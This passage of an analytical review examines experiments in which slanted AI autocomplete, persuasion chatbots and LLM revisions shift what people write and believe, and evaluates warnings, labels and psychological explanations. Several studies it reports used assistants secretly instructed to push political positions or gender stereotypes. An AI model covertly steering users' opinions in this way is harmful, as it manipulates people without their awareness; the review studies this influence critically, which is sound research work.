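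The overall average shift of 0.45 points also doesn't show whether the people who accepted no suggestions changed. If they hadn't, the other 70% would have had to shift by about 0.64 points on average, which is possible.

Some separate evidence indicates that suggestions influence writing without being copied. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, asked 47 people to complete two writing tasks about a short story by O. Henry, one with an AI suggestion visible and one without. They compared every answer with the AI's text for that task, even when the writer had not seen it, because any two texts about the same story will overlap a little. Answers matched the AI's text more closely when people had seen it, both in word choice and in sentiment about particular subjects. Of the 37 people who said they had used the suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction and only 10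 mentioned its wording. The study was small and exploratory, and it measured text, so it does not show whether rejected suggestions change attitudes.

### Four political topics, with opinions measured weeks earlier

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms (GMOs) and fracking. The researchers surveyed people's opinions weeks before the writing session, then randomly assigned each person one topic. This time the autocomplete used GPT-4. Its suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and GMOs, and conservative on felon voting and fracking, so a general drift to the left or right could not explain a shift towards the AI's position on all four topics.

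In an example from Science News, a participant who was asked whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view," and the autocomplete suggested continuing that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

People who wrote with the biased autocomplete moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while the control group did not. Mor Naaman, the senior author, said the effect appeared across topics and political leanings.

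Measuring opinions in advance solves a problem with the social media experiment, in which the assistants also shifted what people remembered having thought. The gap of several weeks makes it harder for people to repeat their first answer just to be consistent. Subtracting each person's earlier answer also removes lasting differences between people, which makes the estimate more precise for the same number of participants. This method still can't show which individuals the autocomplete persuaded, because people often answer the same question a little differently on different days.

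About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the AI had influenced their thinking. The researchers therefore expected that telling people about the bias would weaken its effect.

### The warning and the debriefing

Naaman's team warned some participants before they wrote the essay and debriefed others immediately afterward. Neither reduced the shift.

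News accounts differ on what the warning covered. Dolan describes a warning about the tool's bias, while Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes one about possible misinformation. According to Science News, the team tested a disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's, which tells users that it can make mistakes. The difference matters because someone told to expect mistakes may check the facts in a suggestion, find them correct and accept a one-sided argument.

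The result is also less precise than "nothing helped" implies. If the researchers split the 1,097 people evenly among four groups (no autocomplete, autocomplete alone, autocomplete with a warning, and autocomplete with a debriefing), and individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, the difference between any two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.17 points. The experiment would then probably have detected a warning that cut a half-point shift in half, but could easily have missed one that cut it by a quarter. Williams-Ceci's wording to Dolan, that telling people about the bias "didn't reliably reduce" the influence, is more accurate.

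The team had expected warnings to work partly because they often help against misinformation. A person who learns that a claim is false has a reason to drop it. But the argument about cruel and unusual punishment is just as strong when it comes from a biased program, and someone who found it convincing may reasonably keep believing it. A biased assistant leaves out the case for the other side, and a warning doesn't supply it.

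In the interviews for *Reactive Writers*, Bhat and colleagues found that writers in the social media task accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. So even a warned writer who judges each suggestion on its merits could approve every one and still end up with a lopsided essay.

The failed debriefing also matters for research ethics. Experimenters who mislead participants usually explain the deception afterwards, partly to undo any harm. If the explanation doesn't reverse a change of opinion, some participants may keep views that the experiment gave them. Disclosing the bias and also giving a good account of the opposing arguments, as Jakesch and colleagues did, might work better than disclosure alone.

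### Warnings that work against chatbots

Warnings have worked when an AI argues with someone in a conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots tried to change the minds of 3,208 Americans about housing policy or other political topics. Before the chat, some participants read a short notice explaining that language models can be prompted to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. The notice reduced the change in attitudes by an estimated 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). It did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

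The estimate of one half depends on how the results are combined. Orchinik and Rand converted each result to a percentage before averaging. When they averaged points on the 100-point scale instead, the warnings reduced the change by 2.06 points, about a quarter of the 8.42-point average change without a warning. The warnings helped under both methods, but if the true reduction is nearer a quarter, the autocomplete experiment might have failed to detect a similar effect.

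DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that a more pointed message reduced persuasion by 28%. They told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party, and showed them a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. These participants wrote more and argued back more in the conversations that followed.

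When a chatbot presents an argument, the user replies to it, so a user who has been warned can object. People writing with autocomplete have less opportunity to object, because it suggests the rest of their own sentence and they either accept it or keep typing. This could explain why warnings seem to work with chatbots but not with autocomplete, but the experiments also differed in their topics, warnings and precision. Giving the same warning to people chatting and people writing essays would test the explanation directly.

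Timing alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need to see a warning "in the moment, alongside the biased suggestions", but Orchinik and Rand's warning worked even though they showed it only before the conversation. Leaving out the direction of the bias may not explain why the warnings failed with autocomplete either, since Orchinik and Rand found no significant difference between the general notice and a version that named the side the chatbot would take.

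Warnings can also do harm by making people resist accurate corrections. DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT to truthfully correct economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, 34% of people gave up the misconception entirely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning.

### What a label tells the user

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this information protects people, in an experiment where 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy.

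| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| An "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label made no meaningful difference, though nearly everyone who saw it remembered it. It gave people little new information, since at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, said they had been talking to an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), labels naming an AI or human author also had no significant effect on how far written messages changed people's attitudes, even though 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it.

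People using autocomplete already know that software produces the suggestions, so labeling them as such would probably achieve little. Disclosing the purpose of the suggestions looks more promising, but the evidence that this works comes from a chat, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested disclosing the purpose together with the method and the instruction to conceal them. This kind of disclosure also requires a company to know about the slant and describe it honestly, and a company whose model picked up its slant from training data has no hidden purpose to disclose.

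### Changing the moment of choice

Another approach is to make accepting a suggestion less automatic. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave university students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion recommended a theory that was invented or misapplied, with fictitious references. Students who had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who only had to choose. Both groups accepted sound suggestions about equally often.

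Many of the justifications were superficial, so having to stop may explain some of the effect. The flaws were also errors that a careful reader could find. A suggestion can be accurate and still one-sided, and a writer asked to justify accepting it might think of more reasons to agree. Tao and colleagues did not measure attitudes. Their method would be hard to use with autocomplete, because writing a justification for every half-sentence would take longer than typing the essay.

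Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tried something less disruptive with 149 people in India and the United States. Before writing with autocomplete, some saw charts of an AI's answers to questions about topics such as family, religion and trust. The AI's share of the finished text was 24% in this group, compared with 36% among people who saw no charts. The reductions were not statistically significant in two other groups, who first answered the same questions about their own values. The analysis also appears to treat each person's two essays as independent, which would make the one significant result look more certain than it is.

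Gao and colleagues measured how much AI text people used when writing about topics such as favourite foods and holidays. Using less AI text may not protect people's opinions. If the people who accepted no suggestions in the standardized testing experiment really did shift their opinions, a remedy has to reduce the influence of suggestions that writers read and reject.

Welzel and Vincent built an editor with bars beside the draft that show how closely it resembles any AI text the writer has consulted. Only four students tried it. One worked to bring the bars down, but another saw them and decided there was room to rely on the AI more.

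Developers can also change the suggestions themselves, which requires nothing of the writer. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), 123 students wrote career plans for fictional graduates whose biographies differed only in name and pronouns. When students used an assistant instructed to follow gender stereotypes, the share of sentences describing independence or achievement was 24 percentage points higher in plans for men than in plans for women. The gap was 12 points when they wrote alone and 3 points with an assistant instructed to ignore gender. These figures are rough, since each group wrote only about 20 plans for each gender, and they measure text, not beliefs. But they suggest that removing a slant from the suggestions can work where warning people about it might not.

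As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before turning to AI, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine." Researchers could test this by switching on autocomplete only after a writer has listed some arguments. They could also test a notice beside each biased suggestion, as Williams-Ceci proposes, or pair each suggestion with one for the other side, which would supply the arguments that a warning leaves out.

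### How long the shift lasts

Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured attitudes only shortly after people had written, so the shift could have faded by the next day. The closest evidence on how long it might last comes from chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people in the UK discussed political issues with GPT-4o, and 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. If autocomplete followed the same pattern, a half-point shift would shrink to about 0.2 points in a month. Like the week-long chatbot results in the previous section, this is only a rough guide to autocomplete.

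Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. For autocomplete to do that, the shift would have to last until polling day and change how people vote, and the experiments measured neither. The control group in the second experiment did not drift towards the AI's positions over several weeks, so surveying everyone again after a similar interval would show how much of the shift remained.

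## Why a suggestion changes what a writer says and thinks

The experiments on social media posts and policy essays measured finished texts and survey answers, so they don't show what happened while people were writing. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 writers about their own writing sessions. They recruited people in the United States and the UK through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave them the social media task with one of its two slanted assistants. Each writer then joined a video call of 30 to 45 minutes. The interviewer replayed the session, paused it where a suggestion appeared or the writer accepted or rejected one, and asked questions such as "What were you planning to write here?"

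A replay helps people remember, but they can still invent reasons for split-second choices. All 19 interviewees also had an assistant, so the interviews don't allow a comparison with people writing alone. The researchers used the logs of the earlier experiment for that comparison.

### From having an idea to judging one

Suggestions often appeared just when the writer was working out what to say next. One trained writer said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This writer began typing fast to keep the suggestions from appearing.

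Judging from the logs, writers also spent time reading the suggestions. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of a typical session, and they appeared only while the writer wasn't typing. Bhat and colleagues calculated that the same software would have shown suggestions for only 72 seconds to people who wrote without them, because those people paused less. They conclude that writers who saw suggestions spent at least the difference, roughly 40 seconds, reading and judging them.

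Writers judged a suggestion mainly by whether they agreed with it, which is an easier test to pass than whether they would have thought of it themselves. "For me, suggestions are more like a default," one said. Two writers read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust the assistant, and started pressing the tab key before reading the whole sentence.

After accepting a suggestion, writers often built on it. One had planned to write about how social media helps people with particular interests find each other, but accepted the assistant's more general sentences about connecting people around the world. Having "kind of accepted" the claim, the writer felt a need to explain it and did so with a personal experience. The writer also deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society", which softened the claim but kept the assistant's framing. When asked whether the assistant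 had influenced them, the writer said no, because they had turned down some of its suggestions.

Bhat and colleagues call this pattern reactive writing. The writer's memories and experiences still go into the text, but they support a point that came from the software. This can happen even when the writer disagrees. Two people who disliked the favourable assistant's suggestions wrote rebuttals, so the assistant still influenced what they wrote about.

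In the logs, each suggestion a person saw on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic in the finished post, about two of which the writer had typed. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic was associated with 1.65 times the odds that the writer typed something about it.

The researchers caution that their work is "not strictly causal". Autocomplete continues whatever the writer has typed, so someone who mentions cyberbullying will get suggestions about cyberbullying and will probably write more about it anyway. The suggestions and the text would share a topic even if the writer ignored every suggestion. Random assignment supports a firmer but narrower claim. People given the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, though that comparison includes the suggested text they accepted. The analysis also did not test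 whether the people whose topics changed most were the ones whose opinions changed.

### Why the text changes

The simplest explanation is that people accept a suggestion to save effort, even if it isn't quite what they would have said. If this were the only reason, the slant should be confined to accepted words and largely disappear among people who take their time. In the social media experiment, the slant was smaller among slower writers but did not disappear.

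The interviews suggest that people were saving thought more than time. One writer said that thinking of a sentence took more effort than reading one and deciding whether it was right. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, the AI received only one piece of information for some paragraphs, which was how strongly the writer agreed with a proposition on a scale from 0 to 100, so it had to supply every reason. Writers had already set out their own reasons, yet they edited fewer than 30% of these paragraphs. Many may have found the AI's reasons acceptable even though they had started with different ones.

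A suggestion can also remind people of things to mention. If so, its topics should appear in text that writers typed themselves, even when they argue against the suggestion. The rebuttals are consistent with this, as is one writer's comment that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would not have come to mind without the assistant. Reminders can change what a text discusses without changing the position it takes, but writers reminded only of harms will tend to write critical posts.

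Writers may also take suggestions as a sign of what tone is expected. A reviewer who keeps seeing praise may conclude that reviews are supposed to be kind, as did the film reviewer who worried about being "too much of a downer". If this effect were strong, the tone of what people type themselves should change even on topics the software never raised. There is little evidence of that. In the chat experiment with deliberately positive and negative replies, the messages people typed themselves hardly differed. Jakesch and colleagues also found little sign in participants' comments about the assistant that people felt obliged to go along with it.

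In the social media experiment, the slant was present from the first sentence. This does not help to choose among these explanations, because a suggestion could appear before the writer had finished that sentence, and could save effort, supply a topic and set a tone all at once. The other evidence favours convenience and reminders, which probably work together.

### Five ways an attitude could change

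None of this explains why people answered a later survey differently, when there were no suggestions on the screen. One possibility is that the assistant convinced them with arguments they hadn't considered.

Another reason is that writers defer to a source that seems expert. When the assistant supported their view, 84% of Jakesch's participants called it knowledgeable, and when it opposed their view, only 15% said it wasn't knowledgeable. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed thought the suggested sentences sounded like they came from someone who had researched the topic, and so "kinda started believing in it."

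The remaining explanations come from an older line of psychology, in which the act of writing changes the writer. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the policy essay experiments, listed three in an interview with Dolan and said that the experiments were not designed to tell them apart:

- **Cognitive dissonance** is the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts, such as "I oppose this" and "I have just argued for it". People can relieve it by changing their attitude to match what they wrote.
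- **Self-perception** involves no discomfort. People who are unsure of their attitude work it out from their own behaviour, much as an observer would: "I wrote three paragraphs in favour, so I must be in favour."
- **Biased scanning** means that arguing for one side brings that side's points to mind. When someone then asks for an opinion, those points are the easiest to recall and so carry the most weight.

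### Writing against one's own view

The classic dissonance experiments have people argue for something they oppose. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid participants either a small or a large reward for acting against their attitude. According to Festinger's dissonance theory, a large reward gives people enough reason for what they did, so only the small one should leave them with an inconsistency to resolve. Later researchers varied choice instead, reminding some participants that they were free to refuse and simply telling others to begin. Those who feel free to refuse have no outside excuse, so their attitudes should change more.

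In a typical experiment from 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper asked students who opposed a campus alcohol ban to write in favour of it. Students who were given a choice about whether to write changed their attitudes much more than those who were not (d = 2.40). An effect that large is hard to believe because each group had only ten people.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues ran a version of this experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). In most laboratories, two groups of students spent up to five minutes writing arguments for a tuition increase at their own university. One group was told that taking part was voluntary and signed a form to confirm it, while the other was just told to start. A third group was also free to refuse but wrote about other policies.

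| | Free to refuse | Told to start | Wrote about other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the policy after writing | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Rise in support since an earlier session | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

Writing the arguments shifted attitudes (d = 0.26), but being free to refuse made no difference (d = −0.03). The shift was about as large as the one the assistants produced in survey answers in the social media experiment (d = 0.22 and 0.19). The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but a few minutes of arguing for one side can evidently move an attitude that far without any AI.

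The result counts against the standard version of dissonance theory, in which free choice is essential. The students who argued for the policy did feel more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other policies, as the theory predicts. But among those free to refuse, the ones who felt worse ended up less favourable to the policy. If people changed their minds to relieve discomfort, the ones who felt worse should have ended up more favourable. Vaidis and colleagues think the discomfort also counts against self-perception theory, which doesn't involve discomfort. That seems too strong, because people could feel uncomfortable about an essay and separately infer their own attitude from having written it.

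Critics replied that the students told to start may have felt dissonance too, because they had felt fairly free to decline, rating that freedom at 4.44 on a scale from 1 to 9. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answer that nine earlier studies found even higher ratings in such groups and were still presented as support for dissonance theory. They agree that one failed replication doesn't disprove it, but they also show that the older evidence is weak, since most of the earlier experiments had fewer than 25 people per group.

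### Which explanations fit the autocomplete results

The policy essay experiments provide three results to check the explanations against. The table shows the shift in attitude expected under each explanation.

| Explanation | After reading a list of the same arguments | After a warning about bias | Among people who accept no suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information | As large as with autocomplete | About the same, if the arguments are sound | Some shift |
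| Deference to an expert | As large, if readers trust the list equally | Smaller | Little or none |
| Cognitive dissonance | Smaller | Smaller, if people blame the software for their text | None, unless what they typed also leaned |
| Self-perception | Smaller | Smaller, if people credit the software with their text | None, unless what they typed also leaned |
| Biased scanning | Smaller, if people think about the list less | About the same | Some shift |
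| **Observed** | **Smaller** | **No detectable reduction** | **Some shift** |

Of the possible explanations, deference to the assistant fits the evidence worst. A warning that the assistant is biased should make writers defer to it less, but the warning had no detectable effect, perhaps because it was too mild to reduce their trust.

New information can't explain the whole shift, because the list contained similar arguments and had less effect. Jakesch and colleagues also argue that information would have persuaded people gradually, whereas the posts leaned toward the suggested view from the first sentence. But the posts record only what people wrote, and the researchers measured attitudes only once, at the end, so the study can't show when opinions changed. A single suggestion could also contain a complete argument, so new information could have persuaded some people early.

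The dissonance explanation requires people to act against their own views, but the writers in the interviews mostly accepted text they agreed with. Some had written a more critical post than they intended, but they were comfortable with it because they could have changed it (one said, "I have my free will, I hope").

That sense of control fits self-perception much better, because people who regard every sentence as their own choice have good reason to treat the text as evidence of what they think. This sense of control could also explain why the warning and debriefing failed, since learning that a tool is biased doesn't tell writers which of their sentences came from it. People who accepted no suggestions may also have drawn conclusions from their text, if the suggestions influenced what they typed.

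Biased scanning fits all three results most easily. A person can reject a sentence about addiction and still have addiction in mind a few minutes later, and a warning doesn't supply the points on the other side. But the explanation fits so well partly because it only loosely specifies what a person has in mind. The result for people who accepted no suggestions is also the least reliable of the three, because they chose for themselves whether to accept any.

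Biased scanning and self-perception are therefore the best candidate explanations, though new information may also contribute when a topic is unfamiliar. The first two could both operate in the same person.

### Writers accept some suggestions more readily than others

Whatever changes writers' attitudes, they also decide which suggestions to use, and *When Stereotypes GTG* shows how much this matters. In this phone-keyboard experiment, 340 people continued seven stories each with word suggestions, and 74 did so without them. One story began with a detective and left his partner's gender open, while others introduced a doctor or a new president.

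| Male characters for every female one | No suggestions | Male character suggested | Female character suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |

Suggesting men made no statistically significant difference, partly because most people already wrote about men. Suggesting women narrowed the gap but did not close it, partly because writers rejected those suggestions more often.

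These numbers give an estimate of what a balanced keyboard would do. With 10.3 male partners for every female one, women make up about 9% of the partners whose gender is clear. With 1.4, they make up about 42%. If half the writers had a keyboard that suggested a man and half had one that suggested a woman, women would make up the average of these two shares, about 25.5%. This is well above the 13% in stories written without suggestions but far from half. To reach 26.3%, the share of US detectives who were women in 2023, the keyboard would have to suggest a woman 52% of the time.

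The experiment did not test showing "he" and "she" side by side, as a real keyboard might. Writers might then accept the female suggestions even less often, because the more familiar choice would be just as easy to tap.

The software sometimes suggested words that would make the president threatening, but only 8 of the 162 stories written with those suggestions had a threatening president. The stories matched the suggested gender more often than the suggested character, so people who got these suggestions wrote more stories about benevolent female presidents.

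People also differed in how they filtered suggestions. Participants who said their close friends saw women as more competent than men wrote about more female detectives when the software suggested them. People with only elementary English overrode the fewest suggestions, so slanted suggestions may influence their writing most.

Suggestions probably influence invented stories more than factual writing, where someone describing a doctor they visited won't change the doctor's gender because an assistant suggested "she". But people filter suggestions in opinion writing too. In the social media experiment, they accepted more text from an assistant that agreed with them. A developer who checks only whether suggestions are balanced could therefore miss a slant that appears when people choose which ones to accept.

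This filter protects the text better than the writer, who has to read a suggestion before rejecting it. If biased scanning is right, reading may be enough to change an attitude. The stereotype experiment can't test this because it measured beliefs only at the end, after a one-minute break with a video of kittens, which the researchers included to reduce any influence from the suggestions.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

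Researchers could separate biased scanning from self-perception by varying what people do between finishing an essay and answering the survey. Everyone would report their opinion several weeks before writing. Three groups would then write with the same slanted autocomplete, and two would write without it.

After writing, the first autocomplete group would do an unrelated task, the second would write down three arguments for the side the software had left out, and the third would reread their essays with every accepted word highlighted and a note that the software had supplied it. Of the people who wrote alone, half would do the unrelated task and half would list the same kind of arguments, which is necessary because listing arguments can change opinions by itself.

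If biased scanning is responsible, listing the missing arguments should bring the autocomplete group closer to the people who wrote alone and did the same exercise. Highlighting should do little, because the one-sided points would still be fresh in their minds. If people are inferring their attitudes from their essays, highlighting should reduce the shift, because it gives them a reason to disown part of the text. Listing arguments should then matter less, since the essay would still be evidence of what they think. Dissonance could also make highlighting effective, but then the shift should occur mostly among people who had opposed the position the software suggested weeks before they wrote.

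Suppose the usual shift is 0.45 points on a five-point scale and individual changes have a standard deviation of one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that listing arguments halves the shift, researchers would need about 620 people in each of the experiment's five groups. The total of 3,100 is about 500 more than in the two policy essay experiments combined.

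## Essays and peer reviews revised or drafted by language models

When a chatbot revises a draft, the writer can undo only the changes they notice. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in student essays, essays drafted with a chatbot, and reviews of scientific papers. Unlike the assistants in the opinion experiments, these models had no hidden instruction to take a side, so any slant was one they show in ordinary use.

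### Revising 86 student essays

In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each draft, and the student revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues later gave the original drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's own. They gave the models five instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, fix the grammar, finish the essay, or expand on its ideas. Each model worked both with and without the expert's comments.

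The students changed the emotional content of their essays very little. When the researchers counted words with the NRC lexicon, the students' revisions usually moved each category by less than 5%. In general revisions, the models increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. (In their introduction, Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as roughly doubling both, which overstates it.)

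The models also used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives. Many adjectives express praise or blame, so some of the extra sentiment may come from a more descriptive style. If a model changes "these cars crash less" to "these cars offer a safer, more reliable alternative", the number of positive words goes up but the claim stays nearly the same.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models reframe arguments in more positive terms. In one of their examples, a student listed four objections to self-driving cars before deciding that the benefits were greater. GPT-5 mini kept the conclusion but reduced the objections to a clause about the technology being imperfect and needing development and regulation. Across all the essays, though, both positive and negative words increased, and whether the essays became more positive overall depends on how one combines the two counts.

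### Two formulas, two verdicts

Suppose 4% of the words in a draft are positive and 2% are negative. A model then increases the positive words by 45% and the negative words by 30%, each near the middle of its range.

| | Draft | Revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words | 4.0% | 5.8% | +45% |
| Negative words | 2.0% | 2.6% | +30% |
| Positive minus negative | 2.0 points | 3.2 points | +60% |
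| Positive divided by negative | 2.00 | 2.23 | +12% |

Subtracting negative words from positive words would suggest that the essay became much more positive, while dividing positive by negative would show only a slight change. The difference grows so much because it increases even when both kinds of word rise by the same percentage. If a model had increased positive words by 37% and negative words by 38%, the ratio would have stayed at about 2, but the difference would still have grown by 36%.

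For a critical essay, the two formulas can even show sentiment shifting in opposite directions. Suppose 2% of the draft's words are positive and 4% are negative, and the model raises these shares by the percentages in the table. The revision then has 2.9% positive words and 5.2% negative ones. The essay looks more negative by the difference, which falls from −2.0 to −2.3, but more positive by the ratio, which rises from 0.50 to 0.56.

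The counts therefore support the claim that the models made the essays more emotional, but they are weaker evidence that the models made them more positive.

### When the instruction is to change little

Models told to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count" used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The paper describes this as a request for minimal edits, but the prompt, which is given in the appendix, did not ask the model to change as little as possible. The result is therefore little evidence of how a model behaves when someone does ask for that.

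The instruction to fix only grammar is a better test, and the models mostly followed it. To measure changes in content, the researchers converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and calculated how far each revision moved it. Without the expert's comments, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.039 with Gemini and 0.051 with GPT-5 mini. Edits made under the "minimal" instruction moved them by 0.347 and 0.240, at least four times as far.

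Adding the expert's comments made the grammar edits larger. The shift measured with a second embedding rose from 0.012 to 0.033 with Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 with GPT-5 mini. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request to fix the grammar. For grammar edits, the comments seem to have moved revisions further from what the author wanted, although Abdulhai and colleagues present them as guidance that should keep revisions closer to it.

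A grammar edit can damage an argument. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude's grammar edit changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which supports the cars, although the conclusion was still against them. The edit also removed "perhaps", making the conclusion more confident.

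A sentiment count would barely register that change, because the edit uses almost the same words in a different order. An author skimming the revision for mistakes might not notice it either. Abdulhai and colleagues also say the models moved essays towards supporting self-driving cars, but they give examples rather than a count of essays for and against, so it is hard to know how often a revision changed which side an essay took.

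### Drafting an essay with a chatbot

In the second part of the study, 100 people in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to write with a chatbot, GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked.

The researchers classed 28 of the 55 people as light users, who said the chatbot had generated less than 40% of their text and whose chat records were consistent with this. The other 27 were heavy users. Another language model then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral.

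The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy AI users than among people who wrote without AI. If 40% of the essays written without AI had been neutral, for example, the share among heavy users would have been about 68%.

Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. Even so, they were about as satisfied with the result as the people who wrote alone, and reported about as much difficulty writing.

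A chat record in the appendix suggests that the neutrality came from the chatbot. One light user asked how money leads to happiness, and the chatbot began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". It listed several benefits of money, then added that happiness tends to level off above a certain income. The user used the points about stress and freedom in an essay largely in favour of money. Pasting in the chatbot's whole answer would have produced a neutral essay.

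However, the researchers randomized only who had access to the chatbot, and participants decided how heavily to use it. People without a firm opinion may have relied on it more because they had less to write, and their essays might have been neutral even without it.

A fair comparison would include everyone who had the chatbot. If 40% of the light users' essays were neutral, as in the invented example, the share among all 55 would be about 54%. That is 14 points higher than in the group without AI, but the margin of error for groups of this size is about 20 points. Even if the chatbot caused all the extra neutrality, the experiment was probably too small for a randomised comparison to detect it.

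Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the chatbot-written essays did not convey their users' opinions. But the questionnaires never asked people how much they agreed that money leads to happiness, so nobody can compare the essays with those opinions. Some heavy users may have believed that it depends, which is a sensible answer to the question. When heavy users complained that the essay was not in their voice, they could have meant its style.

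Slanted autocomplete shifted essays towards one side in the experiments that tested it, whereas the models here probably shifted them towards the middle. Either shift could lead a reader to misjudge what the writers think, but a drift towards neutrality would make a divided population look less divided.

### Peer reviews at a machine-learning conference

People writing for a small payment may not care much about the result. Reviewers of scientific papers have more at stake, because other researchers read their reviews and the scores help decide which papers a conference accepts. The third part of the study covers the 2026 meeting of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews.

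Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, had already analysed these reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that the software classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review classed as fully human and one classed as fully AI-generated. They write in the abstract that the AI-generated reviews gave scores a full point higher, but the average scores in their results are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The smaller figure is the better one to use because it is calculated from the reported averages.

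According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), human-written papers in Pangram's data scored about a point higher in AI reviews than fully AI-generated papers did.

The reviews also differed in what they discussed. A language model labeled each review with up to three strengths and three weaknesses from a fixed list of topics. The table shows each topic's count as a share of the labels the reviews could have received.

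| | Human reviews | AI-generated reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a weakness | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| Writing and presentation, as a weakness | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Generalization, as a weakness | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 0.6% | 1.5% |

Complaints about unclear writing were more than twice as common in human reviews as in AI-generated ones. The AI-generated reviews more often included questions about whether a method would work on other problems or at a larger scale, which a reviewer can ask about almost any paper. An author who gets only AI-generated reviews may never learn that people find the paper confusing.

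### How far to trust the labels

Pangram's software rarely mistakes purely human writing for AI. When Emi tested it on reviews from 2022, it classed none as fully AI-generated. Organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, cite audits in which its false-alarm rate was below 0.1%.

Reviews written by people and then polished by AI are harder to classify. ICLR let reviewers use language models for spelling and grammar. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on such text in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They had language models polish reviews from 2017 or earlier without changing the content. Pangram's software labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews and none of the originals as AI-written, though some of the originals may have been in its training data.

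Saha and colleagues warn that the 21% estimate may be too high for this reason. Correcting for light polishing alone would not lower it much. If 30,000 of the conference's roughly 75,000 reviews were human reviews lightly polished by AI, a 3.1% error rate would mislabel about 930 of them, or a little over 1% of all reviews.

A bigger problem arises when a reviewer reads the paper, notes the main points and asks a chatbot to write them up. Software may class the result as fully AI-generated, although the opinion and the score are the reviewer's own. The 21% is therefore a better estimate of how many reviews were worded by AI than of how many reviewers let AI judge the paper.

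Abdulhai and colleagues argue that reviewers had strong reasons to be careful, partly because the conference, ICLR, prohibited AI-generated reviews. By ICLR's own account, the policy was less strict and required reviewers to disclose their use of language models and take responsibility for the output. Some reviewers may have thought a chatbot-written review was acceptable as long as they agreed with it.

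### Lenient models or lenient reviewers

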